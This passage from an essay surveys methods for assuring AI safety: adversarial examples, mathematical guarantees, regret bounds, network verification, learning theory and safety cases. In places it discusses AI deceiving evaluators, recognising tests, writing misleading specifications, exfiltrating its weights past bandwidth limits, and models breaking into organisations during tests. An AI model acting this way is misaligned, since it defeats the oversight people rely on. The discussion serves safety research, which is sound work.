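Steinhardt's main example for the second argument is *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers described them in 2013. Networks have since changed greatly and can now learn a task from a few examples, but he knew of none that was immune. The best partial remedy, training on such inputs, had also stayed the same. He draws a parallel with biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Their work led to discoveries about genes that also apply to people, although some colleagues had thought the viruses too simple to teach them much.

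A reader of Steinhardt's argument objected that those biologists already knew a good deal about people and could look for what people and bacteria had in common. Someone who had never seen a human and studied only bacteria might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two. This is a fair objection to trusting any single finding. Steinhardt would presumably reply that researchers have to work out why a finding holds and what might stop it from holding, as he says himself.

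The finding Steinhardt relies on most is about a weakness, so acting on it is the cautious choice. If every known network has a weakness, developers should plan for the next one to have it too, and they lose little if they are mistaken. They need much stronger evidence to assume that a good property will persist. Steinhardt does expect one to persist. He thinks capable networks will extend what they have learned in fairly sensible ways, and rates them about 8 on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 10 for exactly what people intended. Emergent misalignment, discovered three years later, fits this only in part. The models' behaviour had a recognisable pattern, as he predicted, but it was far from what anyone wanted.

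In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly expects superhuman systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current models, so that developers can test safety methods on today's systems. He also concludes that a method which shows no sign of working now probably won't work later. This second inference is safer than the first, because a method can work on current models for reasons that won't apply to later ones. For example, a test may work now only because models don't yet recognise it as a test.

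Steinhardt accepts that measurements could fail completely on an AI that was much smarter than people and deliberately deceiving them. He thinks nobody could rescue the situation at that point, so researchers should experiment on earlier systems to learn how to avoid training such an AI. Their findings wouldn't have to hold for a deceptive superintelligence, but people would have to notice, while their measurements still worked, that a model was starting to become one.

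## Could a mathematical guarantee for advanced AI be built?

A test can mislead if the AI system recognises it as a test. A proof about what the system can do avoids this weakness because it covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those in which nobody is watching. Several research programmes aim to produce proofs about AI, or slightly weaker guarantees, and they differ most in the assumptions they require.

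### A gatekeeper for a DNA machine

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Steve Omohundro and others proposed what they called *guaranteed safe AI*. Their designs have three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. Anyone can check the proof. It may allow for chance, so that for every world *m* the model permits,

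*P*ₘ(no unacceptable effect) ≥ 1 − *ε*

where *ε* is some small risk that people have agreed to accept.

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had already used DNA synthesis machines as an example. These machines build strands of DNA from a computer file, one chemical unit (a base) at a time, and an AI might use one to make a dangerous virus. Omohundro would put a small program, a *gatekeeper*, between the AI and the machine. With some made-up figures, the three parts might look like this:

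1. The world model describes the machine. It adds the base named in each command, gets at most one base in a thousand wrong, and takes commands only from the gatekeeper.
2. The specification lets the machine start only on sequences that a biosafety board has approved.
3. The verifier proves that the gatekeeper's code never passes on any other sequence.

The proof in the last step is ordinary software verification, and a much smaller job than seL4.

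The chemistry is harder to deal with. If each base is correct 99.9% of the time, a strand of 200 bases is perfect only 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰), so nobody can prove that the machine makes only approved molecules. But someone could still prove a limit on the danger. Suppose errors are independent and a dangerous sequence differs from the approved one in ten places. The chance of errors in all ten is at most 10⁻³⁰, so even an order of 10¹⁵ strands would almost certainly not contain the dangerous one. But if the two sequences differ in only one place, the same order could contain hundreds of billions of dangerous strands.

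The board therefore has to know which sequences are dangerous, and it can't learn that from the model of the machine. A customer could also order two approved strands and join them in a laboratory. A million approved strands form a trillion ordered pairs, far too many for a board to review.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In a 2024 critique of such proposals, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, and that biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so nobody can calculate what a new molecule will do in a human body. Even someone who had the rules would need to know the body's state in far more detail than anyone can measure.

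Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary experience. This reply is weak because, as another participant pointed out, someone who knew only those laws couldn't predict how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use higher-level models, which rest partly on measurements and can leave things out, as Moisseiff's did.

His other reply is much better. He wants engineers to design systems whose safety is easy to prove, such as a machine that rejects any order not on a list. He isn't asking anyone to prove that a strand of DNA is harmless, or to verify any system that already exists.

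One critic answered that engineers' design rules work because the people who follow them want to succeed. The critic believed that someone could deliberately design a bridge that met all the current rules and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that today's practices probably won't withstand powerful opponents, but saw this as a reason to use proof, since an attacker looks for the rare input that tests miss.

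A proof protects against such an attacker only if the model includes every channel he can use. Another participant imagined a program that sends ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule that out, the verifier would need a model of every computer the program could reach. An AI could also set up its own laboratory, with no gatekeeper. Omohundro called hidden AIs a potentially huge problem, and his long-term plan would have every AI run on a single proven infrastructure. That would require agreement among governments, which a mathematical proof cannot secure.

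Dickson seems right that nobody can yet prove that an AI's effects on the world will be harmless. Omohundro also seems right that people can prove useful things about the machines an AI might misuse.

The best-funded attempt has moved toward the smaller claim. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, backed Dalrymple's programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives the original aims as showing that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In November, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped choosing a team for one of the programme's main parts and had widened another into a toolkit for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme will apply these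 tools to cybersecurity, and attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI. ARIA didn't conclude that the original aim was impossible, but it now funds work closer to the verification of seL4.

### Two buttons

Kosoy's programme concerns what can be guaranteed about an agent that has to learn how its world works, without starting from a finished world model.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) measures success by *regret*, the difference between an agent's expected reward and the expected reward of the best strategy for the same environment. A *regret bound* is a theorem that limits this difference for every environment in some class. Suppose one of two buttons always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, but it can switch at any time. If it tries each button once and then keeps pressing the better one, it loses at most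 1 in total, so its average regret over 1,000 presses is at most 0.001 per press.

Now suppose that the agent's first press is final. One button pays 1 per round forever and the other pays 0 forever, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand differs between the two cases. If it presses A with probability *p*, its expected loss per round is

- 1 − *p* if A is the good button
- *p* if B is the good button

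These add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. An agent that flips a fair coin has an expected loss of one half in both cases, and no strategy has a better worst case.

More computing power won't help, because the agent has no relevant data to compute with. Practice on other buttons helps only if the agent has a reason to think they resemble this one, and that reason has to come from outside its experience of these two buttons. Similarly, Froude's reason for trusting a model ship couldn't come from the full-size ship, because he hadn't built it.

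A critic of Kosoy's programme argued that an agent should give up on guarantees that hold in every environment and act on its best beliefs. On this view, an agent that is 99% sure A is good should press A and accept an expected loss of 0.01. Kosoy objected that this makes everything depend on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that starts out believing that lifting its left arm may send it to hell will never lift the arm, so it will never find out that it was wrong.

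### Asking for help

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) groups the ways around the problem into three types. Researchers can assume that the agent can recover from any error, give it enough knowledge in advance, or let it ask for help.

The first is the most common, and it can be an unstated part of how regret is defined. Some researchers measure regret only against the best an agent could still do from its current position. An agent that has pressed the wrong button then has no further regret, because nothing it does makes any difference. Kosoy notes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

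She lets the agent hand a decision to an adviser instead. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a best action with at least some small probability. In the two-button case, the agent's first hypothesis is that A is good and the adviser would press A, and its second is that B is good and the adviser would press B. Neither button is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent asks for help. If the adviser presses A, the agent can discard the second hypothesis and needs no more help.

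For a list of *N* hypotheses, Kosoy proved a bound on average regret that grows roughly as

*N*^(3/2) × *H*^(−1/4)

where *H* is how many rounds ahead the agent effectively plans. An agent that plans 10,000 times as far ahead has a bound ten times smaller and needs to ask for help only about ten times as often in total. But if the list grows from 10 hypotheses to 1,000, the bound grows about a thousandfold, and the agent must plan a trillion times as far ahead to make up for it. Regret in practice might be far below the bound, but nobody could use this theorem to certify a system that has to understand the real world.

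The theorem also requires a finite number of possible situations, whereas a real agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this requirement with the assumption that if a mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The possible difference in safety grows in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

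They proved that even with that rule, an agent can face situations where it must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid this dilemma if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a family simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes are harmless. It can then ask less and less often while its total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks to zero. Most learning theorems guarantee only that the average loss shrinks, which could still allow a thousand fatal errors in a million steps.

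In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on average regret shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)) over *T* steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when *n* is 1 and about four million times as many when *n* is 10. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so the agent would first need a much shorter description in which the similarity rule still holds.

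Superintelligence raises a different problem, because the mentor has to recognise traps and may not understand what the AI is doing. Suppose the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and asks for help from somebody who doesn't know how reactors work. When asked about this case, Kosoy suggested having the adviser keep a diary that explains each step. An adviser wouldn't build a reactor without reading an explanation of it, so an AI that learned from the adviser wouldn't either. She admitted that nobody had formally analysed this idea. The agent of Plaut and colleagues learns to do about as well as its mentor, which is safe but may not be what developers want from a superintelligence. Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser, as long as the adviser sometimes happens to take the best action.

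*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also lists problems that remain even without traps. Most regret bounds assume the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. A real agent can't meet this condition exactly, because the world is more complicated than anything it can simulate and may contain other agents that are simulating the agent. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time.

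### Proofs about a trained network

These theorems are about idealised agents. Developers have trained networks, and in principle somebody could prove things directly from a network's parameters.

Many networks consist largely of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If it is known which units are passing numbers on, the rest of the calculation is linear and a verifier can easily find the largest possible output. But with 50 units, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations to consider, or about a quadrillion. Verifiers therefore start by calculating a range of possible values for each unit, which is quick but can give ranges that are much too wide. Suppose two units both output the same number *x*, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges would allow anything from −1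 to 1. It then has to split the problem into cases until the ranges are narrow enough to prove the claim.

In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved properties of networks designed to keep aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 of these units and about 13,000 parameters. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, and a yearly competition between them has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about one two-thousandth the size of Gopher. Most of the networks in the competition are much smaller, and the claims are modest, typically that slight changes to a particular picture won't change the label the network gives it.

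Defining what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than the model's size. To prove that a language model never helps anyone build a weapon, a verifier needs a formula that defines which texts count as help.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, is looking for *heuristic arguments*, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behavior from its structure, treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to. People already reason this way about mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are sevens, but that is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern in the digits.

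Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer only if two internal checks both fail, and that each fails once in a thousand queries. If the failures are assumed to be independent, the starting estimate is one dangerous answer in a million queries. If a researcher finds that both checks depend on the same part of the network, the estimate could rise to one in a thousand. Knight and Leveson showed that this assumption of independence can be badly wrong for programs. ARC's researchers consider it a reasonable default but don't claim that it is true. The estimate is therefore only as good as the search for connections, and it isn't a conservative bound like the one in LA-602.

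Unlike sampling, a heuristic argument might reveal a failure that no sample contains. If a model fails only when its input contains one particular 20-digit number, random queries will almost never trigger the failure, but some part of the network must detect that number.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested methods for estimating how often small language models, with one to four layers, would produce a given rare token. One method extrapolated from the typical values inside the model. Another searched for inputs likely to produce the token, then corrected for how rare those inputs were. Both beat ordinary random sampling, but the second, a more sophisticated form of sampling, did better. The models in this first comparison were too small to show much about which approach will work at scale.

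### Equal scores, different networks

A guarantee about a network's future behaviour also needs some account of how it generalises, and test scores alone don't provide one. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in random details of the training. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. The researchers then tried pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66%.

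*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, can describe hidden differences between networks. It measures how much a network's parameters can vary around a good setting before performance gets worse. Suppose one network's loss rises as *w*² when a parameter moves by *w* from its best value, and another's rises as *w*⁴. To keep the increase below 0.0001, the parameter must stay in a range 0.02 wide in the first network and 0.2 wide in the second. In general, the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ* as the permitted increase in loss, *ε*, gets smaller. The number *λ*, called the *learning coefficient*, is 1/2 for the first network and 1/4 for the second.

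Watanabe proved that an ideal statistical learner with *n* examples tends to settle on the kind of solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + *λ* ln *n*

where *L* is the loss. If two solutions have the same loss, the learner prefers the one with the smaller coefficient. If a more accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower but a coefficient 10 higher, the learner prefers the simpler one until it has about 9,100 examples and then switches. Nothing unusual happens to the data at that point. Kosoy worried about phase transitions that a trend line gives no warning of, and here is a theory that can predict one.

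Researchers have begun to measure the coefficient in real networks. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout the training of a language model with about three million parameters. Changes in the coefficient divided training into stages, in which the model learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then how to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Others tested the method on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, where they could calculate the correct value, and the estimates agreed well with it.

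This is still a long way from forecasting how a larger model will behave. Watanabe's theorem is about an ideal learner, while developers use a cruder training method. The theorem also covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data, whereas McCoy's copies failed on sentences of a different kind. Two networks with different coefficients must differ inside, but we can't tell from the coefficients what either network will do.

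Hoogland compares today's AI to the steam engine, which people built and improved long before thermodynamics explained it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that concepts such as heat and entropy help engineers reason about engines even when they aren't calculating anything. A successful theory can also set limits on designs nobody has yet imagined. Thermodynamics shows that with steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, no engine can turn more than 26% of the heat into work.

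But the thermodynamic limit is about efficiency, and thermodynamics didn't stop boilers from exploding. Preventing explosions took better steel, safety valves, pressure tests and regular inspection, and much of that was trial and error. A theory of learning could be just as deep and still not answer the safety questions people most want to ask.

### When AI writes the proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Dickson had doubted that AI would make verification much easier before it was too late. Omohundro had passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and on this point he was closer to the truth.

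AI is starting to verify software that people use, too. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, describes a four-week project on the encryption behind the Signal messaging app. DeepMind's AI system proved several security properties of the encryption and found no new flaws. When the researchers gave it old versions with known flaws, it identified them and showed that the proof couldn't be completed. This check was useful because a system that approved everything would also have passed the main test. The project covered only parts of the protocol, built on earlier verification work by Signal, and still needed people at key stages. Even so, four weeks is very short compared with the 20 person-years the seL4 proof took.

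Proof is also an unusually good way for a weak system to check a strong one. The program that checks a Lean proof is small and can be much less capable than the AI that wrote the proof. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, even if the AI is dishonest.

Getting the specification right matters a great deal. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A careful reader would notice this omission in a two-line specification, but might not in a two-hundred-page one, especially if an AI that wanted to mislead people had written it.

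Faster proofs therefore leave people with most of the work of writing the specification, which is the hardest part. If writing a specification takes a year and proving that the system meets it takes nine, an AI that proves things a hundred times faster cuts the project from ten years to about thirteen months, twelve of them spent on the specification. People could use some of the time they save to write more specifications and see which ones fail. That would be a big improvement for a kernel or a messaging protocol, but nobody has a specification of "harmless" to start from.

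### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove that a whole system is safe can still make a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI that mix tests and argument.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that could be used in such a case. Developers can argue that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it wouldn't cause one even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The first argument becomes harder to make as systems improve, and evaluation awareness undermines the third.

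The argument from controls can sometimes include a conservative bound. Suppose a company worries that an AI will copy itself to an outside computer. The AI's parameters fill one terabyte, and the company limits the data leaving the building to one gigabyte a day. Copying the parameters would take 1,000 days, or 100 if the AI compressed them tenfold. This calculation doesn't require a theory of how the AI thinks, but it does assume that data can't leave any other way. The company would have to verify that, perhaps by using a verified kernel and inspecting the cables. It could then test whether staff would notice a theft within 100 days, and use the results as further evidence.

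Writing the argument down at least makes it easier to see what needs checking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests that were assumed to be isolated. A safety case for those tests would have had to list that assumption and give evidence for it, and an engineer could have checked the network settings beforehand.

People can also write a safety case without really looking for danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had finished its safety case the year before without properly addressing the fire risk from a hot-air duct close to where leaking fuel could collect. The official review found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.
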